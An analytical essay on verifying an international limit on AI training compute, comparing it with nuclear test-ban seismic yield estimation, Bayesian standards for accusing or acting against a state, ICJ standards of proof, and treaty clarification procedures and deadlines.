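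The remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes before applying the formula. In 1977 the US government adopted a correction of 0.2, about half the value the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh argue for 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The largest tests at Semipalatinsk after 1976 reached magnitude 6.2. The table shows how each correction changes the estimated yield of a test of that magnitude.

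| Correction | Magnitude used | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kilotonnes |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 kilotonnes |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotonnes |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 kilotonnes |

An increase of 0.24 in magnitude doubles the estimated yield, and 0.38 triples it. The Soviet Union seemed to be testing at more than twice the limit under the official correction, but close to the limit under the better correction, and local differences in the rock could explain the small remaining excess.

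More recordings of P waves could not have solved this, because averaging many stations reduces only random error, and every estimate that used the Nevada formula with too small a correction was too high. Long-period surface waves exposed the problem. They lose little strength to the deep rock that weakens P waves, and yields calculated from them were only a third to a quarter of those from the uncorrected Nevada formula. Similarly, testing a suspicious AI model on 50 benchmarks instead of five would not remove the error in an accuser's estimate if the conversion to FLOP came from Llama models and the accused used different methods.

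The United States protested privately to the Soviet Union under President Carter, and from 1981 until 1990 it repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. Some commentators dropped the word "likely". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exploited the uncertainty to delay one. They were not neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had funded seismic research near the Soviet test site. But the evidence from surface waves and the Alaskan test supports their scientific argument.

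### The Joint Verification Experiment

As a remedy, the treaty required that, once it was ratified, each side give the other data on its test sites, including the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct area. Because Washington did not seek ratification, the exchange did not happen until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect. By making ratification harder, the accusations helped delay the data that could have tested them.

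Weapons specialists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats resolve this impasse. As *Lab-to-Lab* describes, they decided to compare their measuring methods in a joint experiment. In 1988 each country set off a nuclear explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotonnes at its own test site and let the other measure it there. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens reveals the yield.

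On-site measurements of the Soviet explosion gave 115 kilotonnes by the American reading and 122 by the Soviet one, according to a newspaper report cited in Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. Seismologists now had a Soviet explosion that foreign experts had measured on the spot, and could compare its yield with its magnitude. The result agreed with the formulas that Sykes and others had already worked out for the site. Sykes's later version is

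mb = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(Y)

By this formula, a 119-kilotonne test has a magnitude of about 6.12. The Nevada formula, with the correction of 0.2, gives a yield of about 280 kilotonnes for that magnitude, which would have looked like a flagrant violation.

CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotonnes, over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department announced that the test had complied. That was reasonable, since CORRTEX had an error of up to 30%, but Washington had made less allowance for error in its estimates of Soviet tests.

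Calibration did not remove all doubt. Sykes found that the strength of P waves varied even within the Soviet site, so he divided the site into three areas and corrected for each separately. The final estimates put five Soviet tests between 157 and 170 kilotonnes. Sykes judged them consistent with compliance, but could not rule out that they exceeded the limit by about 10%. Still, nobody could now seriously suspect tests of twice the limit. In its February 1990 report, the US government no longer called violations "likely", and the Senate approved the treaty that September.

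### What a calibration experiment for AI would be

The closest equivalent would be for each state to train a few models in a data centre where the other's inspectors could measure the computation. Analysts from the other state would then test the models, estimate the computation used to train each one, and compare their estimates with the measurements. The formula has two unknowns, k and b, so the analysts would need more than one model. Runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would let them estimate both. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% of capacity could complete all three in about a month.

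The analysts would then have to extrapolate from 10^24 to the threshold of 10^26, and the findings on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this would be risky. A declared run near the threshold would be a better test, and a laboratory might be doing such a run anyway.

The inspectors would need a trustworthy measurement of the computation, as CORRTEX was supposed to provide for yield. Baker and colleagues suggest that, besides using power meters, inspectors repeat selected portions of a training run on secure chips to check the operator's description of it. The technique needs more research, and they recommend pilot programmes. Daley would start with parallel national or unofficial exercises, before governments commit to negotiating positions. That would also avoid the mistake of 1974, when the drafters made calibration depend on ratification.

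Training methods change much faster than rock does, so a calibration would soon be out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the calibration would be off by a factor of two in less than five months. The states would have to repeat the experiment several times a year, and each time a laboratory would have to use its best methods in front of a competitor's inspectors. An honest laboratory might use older methods to protect its secrets, but this would bring it under suspicion when its next real model appeared to have taken far more computation than it had.

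A dishonest state would want to look more efficient at training than it was, so that it could later attribute the gains from a hidden run to clever engineering. It could do this by training its calibration models on the outputs of a stronger secret model. Inspectors who checked only the chips would miss this, so they would also have to examine the training data, which laboratories guard closely.

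It may be more practical to calibrate the physical measurements instead. At a known site, inspectors could watch several declared runs and record how much electricity the chips used per 10^24 FLOP. That ratio should change more slowly than the relationship between capability and computation. Calibration would not help if the suspected site were secret. A capability jump could still justify a question to the accused in that case, particularly if its model matched a rival's within months, but the answer would have to come from records of chips and power.

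## How much evidence is enough to accuse, inspect or punish

Heavy electricity use, missing chips and a surprisingly good model can all have innocent causes. An accuser that finds one of them still has to estimate how probable a violation is and decide whether that probability justifies its planned response. Questioning the other government requires far less evidence than launching an air strike on a data centre.

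### Updating the odds

The odds of a violation are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Evidence changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none:

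prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

The prior odds are the accuser's odds before seeing the evidence. Suppose an accuser has a list of 1,000 buildings with large electricity loads and knows that exactly one of them hides an undeclared training run. Its method flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The prior odds for any one building are 1/999. A flag raises the odds to 18/999, or about 0.018, a probability of about 1.8%.

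Counting the sites gives the same answer. The method flags about 50 of the 999 innocent sites and has a 90% chance of flagging the guilty one, so a flagged site is only about 2% likely to be guilty. An official who hears that the method correctly clears 95% of innocent sites may well conclude that a flagged site is 95% likely to be guilty, which is about 50 times too high.

The method is much better at clearing buildings. If it does not flag a building, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, and the chance that the building is guilty falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. The accuser can set aside about 950 buildings and concentrate on the rest, with a 10% risk that the guilty one is among those set aside.

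Test-ban monitors face the same problem on a larger scale. Smith reported in 1997 that the planned network would have to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts mistook only one in a thousand for a nuclear test, they would raise 20 false alarms a year.

The example favors the accuser by assuming that at least one of the buildings hosts a hidden run, which a real accuser would not know. If the accuser thought there was only a 10% chance of a hidden run anywhere on the list, the probability that a flagged site hosted one would drop to about 0.2%.

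### Signals that share a cause

More evidence can raise the probability above 1.8%. If a second method with the same error rates also flags the building, multiplying the odds by 18 again gives a probability of about 24%, and a third flag gives 85%. But this calculation is valid only if the methods' errors are independent.

Different kinds of evidence often share the same sources of error. A bitcoin mine, for example, could cause a false alarm in thermal images, electricity records and a count of cooling units. Suppose that 60% of the innocent sites that look hot also have a suspicious electricity load, compared with 95% of guilty ones. For a site that the thermal image has already flagged, the electricity records then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. They raise the probability of guilt from 1.8% to 2.8%, whereas treating the two kinds of evidence as independent would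 have given 24%.

The accuser should judge how probable each new piece of evidence is given everything they have already seen. A customs record of 10,000 AI chips delivered to the building would add much more than another measure of its power use, because a bitcoin mine would explain the power use but not the chips.

Analysts can also create the dependence themselves, as they did in the Kara Sea case. A senior Pentagon official told Smith that the activity at the test site had left the intelligence community "leaning forward and spring-loaded" to conclude that Russia had conducted a nuclear test. An agency can guard against this by having the signal interpreted by analysts who know nothing about the other evidence.

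### When to act

Two mistakes are possible, and the accuser has to weigh one against the other. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of acting against an innocent state, and M the cost of missing a real violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

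The table applies this rule with invented values for harm. A missed violation counts as 100 units of harm throughout. The last column gives the combined likelihood ratio the accuser would need, starting from odds of 1/999.

| Step | Cost if the accused is innocent | Act if the probability exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Inspection | 25 | 20% | 250 |
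| Sanctions | 150 | 60% | 1,500 |
| Military force | 1,900 | 95% | 19,000 |

Questioning an innocent state causes some irritation and reveals what the accuser has been watching. Inspecting it may expose its secrets. Sanctioning it reduces trade for both sides and could end the agreement, and a strike could kill people and start a war. Given these possible harms, one flag from the method above justifies a question, two independent flags justify an inspection, and three justify sanctions but not force.

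The simple rule assumes that acting against a guilty state prevents the whole loss, but asking a question may not. If only one guilty state in ten would stop its run after being asked, asking a guilty state saves 10 units on average instead of 100, and the probability of guilt needed to justify asking rises from 1% to 9%. The accuser would then do better to look for more evidence before asking about a site with a single flag, unless it expects the answer to be informative.

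Force does harm even when the accused is guilty. If a strike on a real violator does harm W, the bar becomes F / (F + M − W). As W approaches M, the bar approaches 100%. If W exceeds M, no evidence is good enough, because the strike does more harm than the violation. This may well be the usual situation between nuclear powers.

Governments may also disagree about M. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to ban artificial superintelligence, predicts that such a system would kill everyone. A government that shared this view might set M at 10,000 units, which would lower the bar for force from 95% to 16%. A government that saw an undeclared run mainly as a commercial advantage might set M at 10, and would then want 94% before it imposed sanctions. The two could agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. The model agreement is especially open to this dispute because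 its threshold is only illustrative.

### The wording of American compliance reports

Governments rarely publish a probability when they accuse each other. The US State Department must report to Congress by 15 April each year on how well other countries are keeping their arms control commitments (Loftis 2020, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*). The reports express degrees of suspicion in words. They described Soviet tests as "likely" violations in the 1980s and later raised "concerns" about China's activity at Lop Nur.

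Spring and Dodge, two analysts at the Heritage Foundation, criticized this vagueness in *Annual Compliance Report* (2012). They called that year's compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. Their complaint is fair, because one reader may take "concerns" to mean a 10% probability and another a 60% probability. But some uncertainty is unavoidable, and graded wording is more honest than a definite statement the evidence does not support. An agreement could keep the grades and tie each one to a range of probabilities.

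The United States skipped the intermediate grades when it accused China over Lop Nur. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the April 2025 report did not mention the alleged Chinese tests, though it repeated an accusation that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, which set off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Ten months later, DiNanno said without qualification that China had "conducted one such yield producing nuclear test", as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether new evidence, a new reading of old evidence or a new policy had prompted the change.

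Some of the evidence behind such statements is secret. The U.S. State Department (2019) writes its compliance report at several levels of classification, so members of Congress may see evidence that the public and other governments do not. Those governments have to decide how far to trust the accuser. If an accuser would claim to have secret proof in 90% of real violations and in 30% of false alarms, whether by mistake or for political reasons, the claim has a likelihood ratio of only 3 for anyone who can't see the proof. Accusers do make honest mistakes. An official who received the CIA's mistaken alert about the Kara Sea told Smith that it conveyed "very high confidence" in an explosion at the test site.

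### What international courts require

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, faced a similar problem in its first case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance, or at least that Albania had known about them.

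Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines. Its evidence of Yugoslavia's involvement came from a witness who described seeing mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this insufficient, holding that such a grave charge requires "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

The Court found by 11 votes to 5 that Albania had known about the minefield, and Britain proved this entirely with circumstantial evidence. The Court reasoned that a state with exclusive control of its territory also controls the direct proof, so the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". First, Albania had watched the channel closely, even firing at passing ships, yet when it learned of the minefield it protested against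 the British minesweepers and not against whoever had laid the mines. Second, its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelaying. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts calculated that laying the mines took at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts also had a small, blacked-out boat sail past a lookout post, and observers there clearly saw and heard it.

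These two sets of facts had no obvious innocent cause in common, so together they were much stronger evidence than either alone. The same reasoning would be useful in a dispute over a hidden run. An accused government might say that a private company had trained the model without its knowledge. The accuser could reply that a 100-megawatt site needs a grid connection and extensive construction, and independent experts could assess whether officials could plausibly have missed it. If the agreement treats knowledge as enough for a violation, the accuser would not also have to prove that the government ordered the run, which would be harder than proving that it knew.

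The Court also ruled unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. Britain had said it needed to secure the evidence before somebody removed it, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The Court rejected that excuse but still used the mines to decide the case. Similarly, an accuser that broke into a data centre's computers to copy the logs might prove a violation but commit an offence of its own.

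The standard for grave charges has changed little since. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), its genocide judgment of 19 November, the International Court of Justice again required "fully conclusive" evidence and held that the certainty needed depends on the seriousness of the allegation. The lawyer Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), considers this practically the same as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. United Nations investigators had used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". The Court treated their findings with some caution but still relied on them because it judged their methods rigorous. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise use a lower standard of proof than the body that rules on the alleged violation.

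The Court asks whether genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from the facts. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, argues that judges need a method for testing whether the evidence supports another explanation and whether that explanation rules out the charge. In a dispute over a hidden training run, proof that a data centre served a chatbot would support the innocent explanation but would not rule out training on the same chips.

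A court demands more certainty as the charge gets worse, because a false finding does more damage, but in the decision rule a graver violation also raises M, which lowers the certainty required. The court's approach suits events that are over, as in the Corfu case, where judgment came almost two and a half years after the explosions. A state that suspects a run is still in progress could prevent the harm by acting, and demanding fully conclusive evidence would usually mean waiting until the model was finished.

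### "Credible" in the draft AI treaty

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets much lower standards. Its proposed agency may carry out a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities" if a majority of its council approves. A state may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and air strikes, on "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to. The action must also be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions.

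The draft defines neither phrase, and the words "information" and "evidence" barely distinguish looking inside a building from bombing it. A low bar for force follows from the drafters' belief about what is at stake, but a state that does not share that belief would be signing up to the same bar. The attacking state would have to publish the purpose of its action and the sites it targeted, but not its evidence. The council would review the action, possibly after the site had been destroyed.

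A negotiated text could be more precise without using numbers. For example, it could require two kinds of evidence that no single innocent cause would explain before an inspection, and either a finding by inspectors or a refusal of access before sanctions.

### Who has to prove what

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. The burden normally lies with the accuser, but the draft treaty does not expressly assign it.

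In the Corfu case the Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But it also said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. An editorial comment of the time, *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the Court had in practice shifted the burden by accepting circumstantial evidence. This is partly right, since Albania's silence and its failure to investigate counted heavily against it. Still, Britain had to produce a persuasive case first, and it lost on the claims for which it had none.

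An AI agreement that placed the whole burden of proof on the accused would be dangerous. The accused would have to prove that none of its chips had taken part in a hidden run, and a rival could use groundless accusations to extract its commercial and military secrets. But requiring the accuser to prove everything would protect violators, because the accused holds the computer logs.

Dividing the burden of proof would avoid both problems. The accuser would have to show enough to justify a question, and the accused would then have to produce the records that only it holds. A refusal would count as evidence, but its weight would depend on how often innocent states refuse. If 90% of guilty states would refuse, and 50% of innocent ones would too because their sites are also used for military work, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the agreement offered access that protected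 military secrets, so that only 10% of innocent states refused, the ratio would be 9.

Drafters can also write a presumption into the treaty so that the accuser doesn't have to prove a disputed point. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser would have to prove that the computation took place but not what it was for.

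### Is "adequate" verification a political choice?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley discusses, argues that monitoring technology alone cannot determine how much verification is enough. Experts can estimate the risk that a violation would go unnoticed, but political leaders decide how much of that risk to accept. Some leaders use the uncertainty to defeat an agreement they oppose for other reasons.

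Daley illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. The United States wanted inspections to determine whether doubtful seismic signals came from nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union could regard them as an opportunity for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. No technical expert had calculated either number. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The negotiations failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

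Technical facts did affect how useful a given number of inspections would be. Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 events in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If only ten events were unexplained, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Three inspections with better seismology could therefore be more useful than seven without it. But seismology could not determine whether a 30% chance of exposure was enough to deter Moscow or satisfy the US Senate.

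One reply to Gallagher is that the parties can measure and agree on error rates before any dispute begins. Daley proposes tests with threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published confidence intervals. A panel trusted by all parties could handle the sensitive parts. A critic could then no longer reject a method merely by imagining a way around it, because somebody could test whether the evasion worked.

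A very low false alarm rate is hard to confirm by testing. If a method raises no false alarms at n innocent sites, the testers can be 95% confident that its true false alarm rate is below about 3/n. Sixty sites are enough to establish a rate below 5%. For a flagged building among the 1,000 to be more likely guilty than innocent, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, and confirming that would take about 3,300 innocent sites without a false alarm. That is more than twice the highest 2023 estimate of the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because the testers would have to build realistic hidden sites, and a real violator would adapt to any method it knew about.

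No experiment can measure the prior odds either. An accuser that initially puts the probability of a hidden run at 0.1% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 ends at 1.8%, while one that starts at 10% ends at 67%. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) includes such judgements in its test for an "effectively verifiable" treaty, which considers the other parties' record of compliance, the consequences of a violation, and whether remedies could come in time to reverse the damage.

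Inspectors report what they found, but governments judge whether a proven violation was an honest error, negligence or a deliberate breach (NDU Press, 2018). A laboratory that exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2% through an accounting mistake would have broken the model agreement, but few governments would want to punish it as severely as one that ran a secret cluster.

Gallagher is therefore right that the final choice is political, but testing can narrow the argument to the prior odds and the harm a mistake would do. The parties could also settle part of that argument in advance by writing into the agreement how strong the evidence must be for each step. Agreeing would be easier then, before either knew whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

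## Asking for clarification: channels and deadlines

A clarification request is the easiest step to justify, but the accused may give an empty answer, and a fast training run may finish before any answer is due. Existing treaties differ widely in how they handle such requests.

### A request under the test ban

Once the CTBT is in force, any party will be able to ask another to clarify anything that "may cause concern" about a forbidden explosion. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2022), does not specify what the request must contain. States should try to clear up a concern "whenever possible" before requesting an inspection, but they may request one at any time.

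The accuser can write directly to the accused, which must answer within 48 hours. Either state may inform the treaty organisation, but neither has to. Alternatively, the accuser can send its question through the Executive Council of 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the accused has 48 hours to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to forward the reply, for a total of 96 hours. The Council also tells every other party about the question and the reply. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for a further one, and then for a Council meeting.

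Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, point out that a state requesting an inspection must report the result of its attempt at clarification or explain why it made none. Israel, India and Pakistan wanted to make clarification compulsory before any inspection, while other negotiators feared that short-lived evidence would disappear during the delay. The compromise doesn't specify how much effort a state must put into seeking clarification. In 2002, officials preparing for the treaty's entry into force began to draft procedures and template letters for clarification requests, but they shelved the work a year later.

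### Four sets of rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows 10 days to answer a request for clarification. Article XI of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty, sets a deadline between those of the test ban treaty and the chemical convention. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to handle questions about their first nuclear arms agreements, had no deadline.

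| | CTBT | Chemical Weapons Convention | Standing Consultative Commission | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any party | Any party | Either government | Any party |
| Who is told | All parties if the request goes through the Council; otherwise the two states decide | The Council informs all parties | Only the two governments, unless both commissioners agree to publish | The head of the secretariat and the Council, at once |
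| Answer due | 48 hours | 10 days | No deadline | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |
| Time if the Council passes messages | 96 hours | 12 days | No council | The Council steps in only afterwards |
| What counts as an answer | Not defined | Enough information to answer the doubt, and an explanation of how it does so | Whatever information a side thinks necessary, given voluntarily | Not defined |
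| If the answer fails | Further question, Council meeting | Further question, expert group, special session; the full conference after 60 days | Raise it again, or take it to political leaders | The Council adjudicates |

An accuser can also request an inspection under every set of rules except the Standing Consultative Commission's. Silence does not count as an admission under any of the four. Under the two multilateral treaties and the AI draft, a state that ignores the deadline breaks a rule, and the accuser can take that violation to the Council. A government that stayed silent in the commission broke no rule, because the commission's charter made providing information voluntary.

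The AI drafters took the chemical convention's 10 days and halved it because digital developments spread so quickly. They add that even five days may be too long. They also hope that a process measured in hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they resort to sabotage or air strikes. This second reason is the better one, but persuading states to wait requires a quick ruling as well as a quick answer, and Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling.

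### What the Standing Consultative Commission settled

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at its missile sites. A 1972 agreement had banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, so new missile silos would have violated it. The Soviet Union replied that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the two sides discussed the silos in 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence collected more information. Early in 1977 the United States accepted the explanation and closed the matter. The Soviet answer was useful because it was specific enough for the United States to check for itself.

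The accused side sometimes changed its behaviour without admitting anything. Moscow complained that shelters over American Minuteman missile silos blocked its view of work inside. Washington said the shelters only protected against the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. Graybeal had an interest in defending the commission, but its record on the silos and shelters supports his point.

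### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission failed to settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar met neither condition. The United States raised the issue in the commission in 1983 and publicly accused the Soviet Union soon afterwards (Podvig and Woolf, *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, 2019). Soviet officials said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain.

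In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They found that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. They largely agreed that it could not run a missile defence, so the violation had little military importance.

Soviet officials conceded more in private. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the negotiator Viktor Karpov acknowledged that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to disable everything except its space-tracking functions and to let Americans confirm this on site, then suggested that Moscow might have to destroy it. Washington insisted that the radar be dismantled. In a statement of 31 August 1988, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), it complained that it had been pressing the matter for more than five years. Mikhail Gorbachev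 agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989. By then American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve a new treaty on long-range weapons while the dispute continued.

Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcome mainly to politics, but they think it helped that both sides argued about the same facts. They contrast this with the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States considered illegal under a 1987 treaty. Washington raised its concern in 2013 but did not name the missile until late 2017, and it never gave Russia the evidence for its central claim. Russia almost certainly knew which missile the Americans meant, but because the accusation was vague, it could reply that it had nothing specific to answer. The treaty ended in 2019.

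The silo question took more than three years to settle, and the radar question took about six. Both structures stayed in place, so the United States could keep observing them. But the commission held regular sessions only about twice a year, and a training run could begin and end between two of them.

### Deadlines and the length of a run

The table shows what share of a run each deadline would take up, for runs that reach the model agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of capacity.

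| Length of run | H100-equivalents needed | 48 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 292,000 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 29 days | 100,000 | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| 100 days | 29,200 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 292 days | 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The accuser will not ask on the first day, so the margin is smaller. Suppose it asks when the run is 60% complete and the accused takes the full five days to answer. In a 100-day run, the answer arrives on day 65, which leaves 35 days for a follow-up question and an inspection. In a 10-day run, it arrives on day 11, after the model is finished.

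But the fastest runs are also the hardest to hide. A cluster of 292,000 H100s would draw about 350 megawatts, so a 10-day run would probably take place at a known data centre. Its operator should already have the meter readings and chip inventory, and 48 hours might well be enough to produce them. A secret site is more likely to be small and slow, so a run there would make little progress in a few extra days. An agreement could therefore set a deadline of 48 hours for declared sites and five or ten days for anything else.

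Even a short deadline gives a violator time to delete logs or move chips. The agreement could require the accused to preserve all records from the moment the request arrives. The 36-hour acknowledgement in the AI draft would then help prove when that duty began.

These deadlines bind only the accused. In the Kara Sea case, Russia answered promptly, by the Arms Control Association's account, but the CIA did not concede until November. The accuser could have a deadline too, perhaps five days to accept the answer or state what is missing from it.

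### Private or public, direct or through a secretariat

Britain told the 2003 review conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had raised its concerns with other members informally and in confidence. Chalmers and Wingo report that this resolved some concerns, as states corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit, but that others remained because nobody still had accurate records of the past activity.

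Formal requests for clarification have been less successful. In 2021, 45 states asked Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia questioned whether the poisoning had happened, published confidential correspondence and sent questions of its own. In 2023, Germany and six other states asked whether Russia had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia denied it and asked Germany a question in return. Neither dispute had been settled when Chalmers and Wingo wrote in 2024. The two formal consultative meetings on biological weapons also ended without a finding.

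This comparison makes private talks look better than they are, because governments tend to save formal requests for the hardest cases, and private talks that fail may leave no public trace. Still, asking privately first has little downside if there is a time limit. Article XI of the AI draft doesn't allow for this step, because the Council hears of every concern immediately. A government could first ask through ordinary diplomacy, or perhaps through the new US-China incident channel, but the other side would have no duty to answer.

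A secretariat can make a request more credible. Before the 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny, the chemical convention's technical staff had confirmed that he was exposed to a nerve agent. They had reached no conclusion about the riot control agents, which Chalmers and Wingo suggest may explain why far fewer states joined Germany's request. If the secretariat of an AI agreement kept the register of chips, it could also check the accused's answer against its own records.

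### A duty to answer and a limit on questions

Voluntary disclosure can work when both sides want to keep the agreement. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted in the Standing Consultative Commission that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, before the Americans raised it. A duty to answer is more useful against a reluctant state, because other governments can see when the state misses a deadline even if they cannot judge the evidence. But a state can satisfy a loosely worded duty with a bare denial. The chemical convention's definition of an answer is stricter. Russia's bare denial about riot control agents does not appear to have met it, but the convention leaves it to the accuser to object and take the matter to the Council.

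An accuser can also abuse the right to ask for clarification. The CTBT's Council can act against frivolous requests for inspections, but Chalmers and Wingo find no similar protection against frivolous questions. The AI draft likewise caps challenge inspections at 20 per country per year but sets no limit on clarification requests, which a rival could use to try to learn secrets.

It would be better to let a state ask once about any site, and require new evidence before it asks about the same site and period again, than to set a low annual cap on questions. The search method in the earlier example flagged about 50 innocent buildings out of 1,000, and an accuser allowed only 20 questions a year could not ask about most of them.

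### What to ask for

A useful request would name the building and the dates, describe the reason for suspicion, and ask for records that the accuser can check against another source. Hourly electricity readings, for example, should come from both the utility and the operator. Suppose they show that a site has averaged 8 megawatts in the 90 days since it opened, for a total of about 17 gigawatt-hours. That is half the minimum of 34 gigawatt-hours that the suspected run would need on H100s, so the run could not have happened there if the site has no other chips. With newer chips that draw 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the minimum falls to about 12 gigawatt-hours, and the readings would not rule out the run.

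The accuser should ask for an inventory of the site's chips, with models, serial numbers and delivery dates that it can compare with manufacturers' sales records. It should also ask the accused to state the site's purpose. That statement is harder to check, but it commits the accused to an account that later evidence may contradict.

Even operators with no forbidden run to hide would have reasons to object to sharing their records. Load records show how busy a company is. An inventory shows how much computing capacity the company has and may reveal which export rules it broke to get that capacity. A site may also have a military purpose. The accused could send the records to the secretariat alone, which would tell the accuser only whether the records rule out a forbidden run. The accuser would then have to trust the secretariat's reading.

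The question also reveals something about the accuser's monitoring. Graybeal warned the senators that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring helped to deter cheating, and that Moscow should not be able to use the commission to learn what the United States could see. An accuser can hide some of what it knows by asking about several sites and a longer period than the one it suspects. If the site is secret, however, any question about it reveals that somebody has found it. The accuser may want to watch the site for a few more weeks before asking, but for each day the accuser waited, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete about 3% of a threshold-sized run.

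## How the accused state can answer

The accused state has to decide how much to reveal. The table lists its possible replies to an accusation about one named site, starting with those that disclose least.

| Reply | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Secrets it costs | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | The government's official position | Whether that position is true | None | Lie |
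| Innocent explanation | That a lawful cause fits the facts | Whether the site also trained a model | The site's purpose | Prepare a cover story |
| Documents | That the site was too small or too new for the run | What a larger site was doing | Customers, contracts, how busy the site is | Alter bills, invent customers |
| Chip inventory | The most computation the listed chips could have done | Chips missing from the list | Total capacity, perhaps illegal purchases | Omit chips or move them out |
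| Records of computation | What the listed chips did | Chips that kept no records | Training methods, customers' data | Invent a training history |
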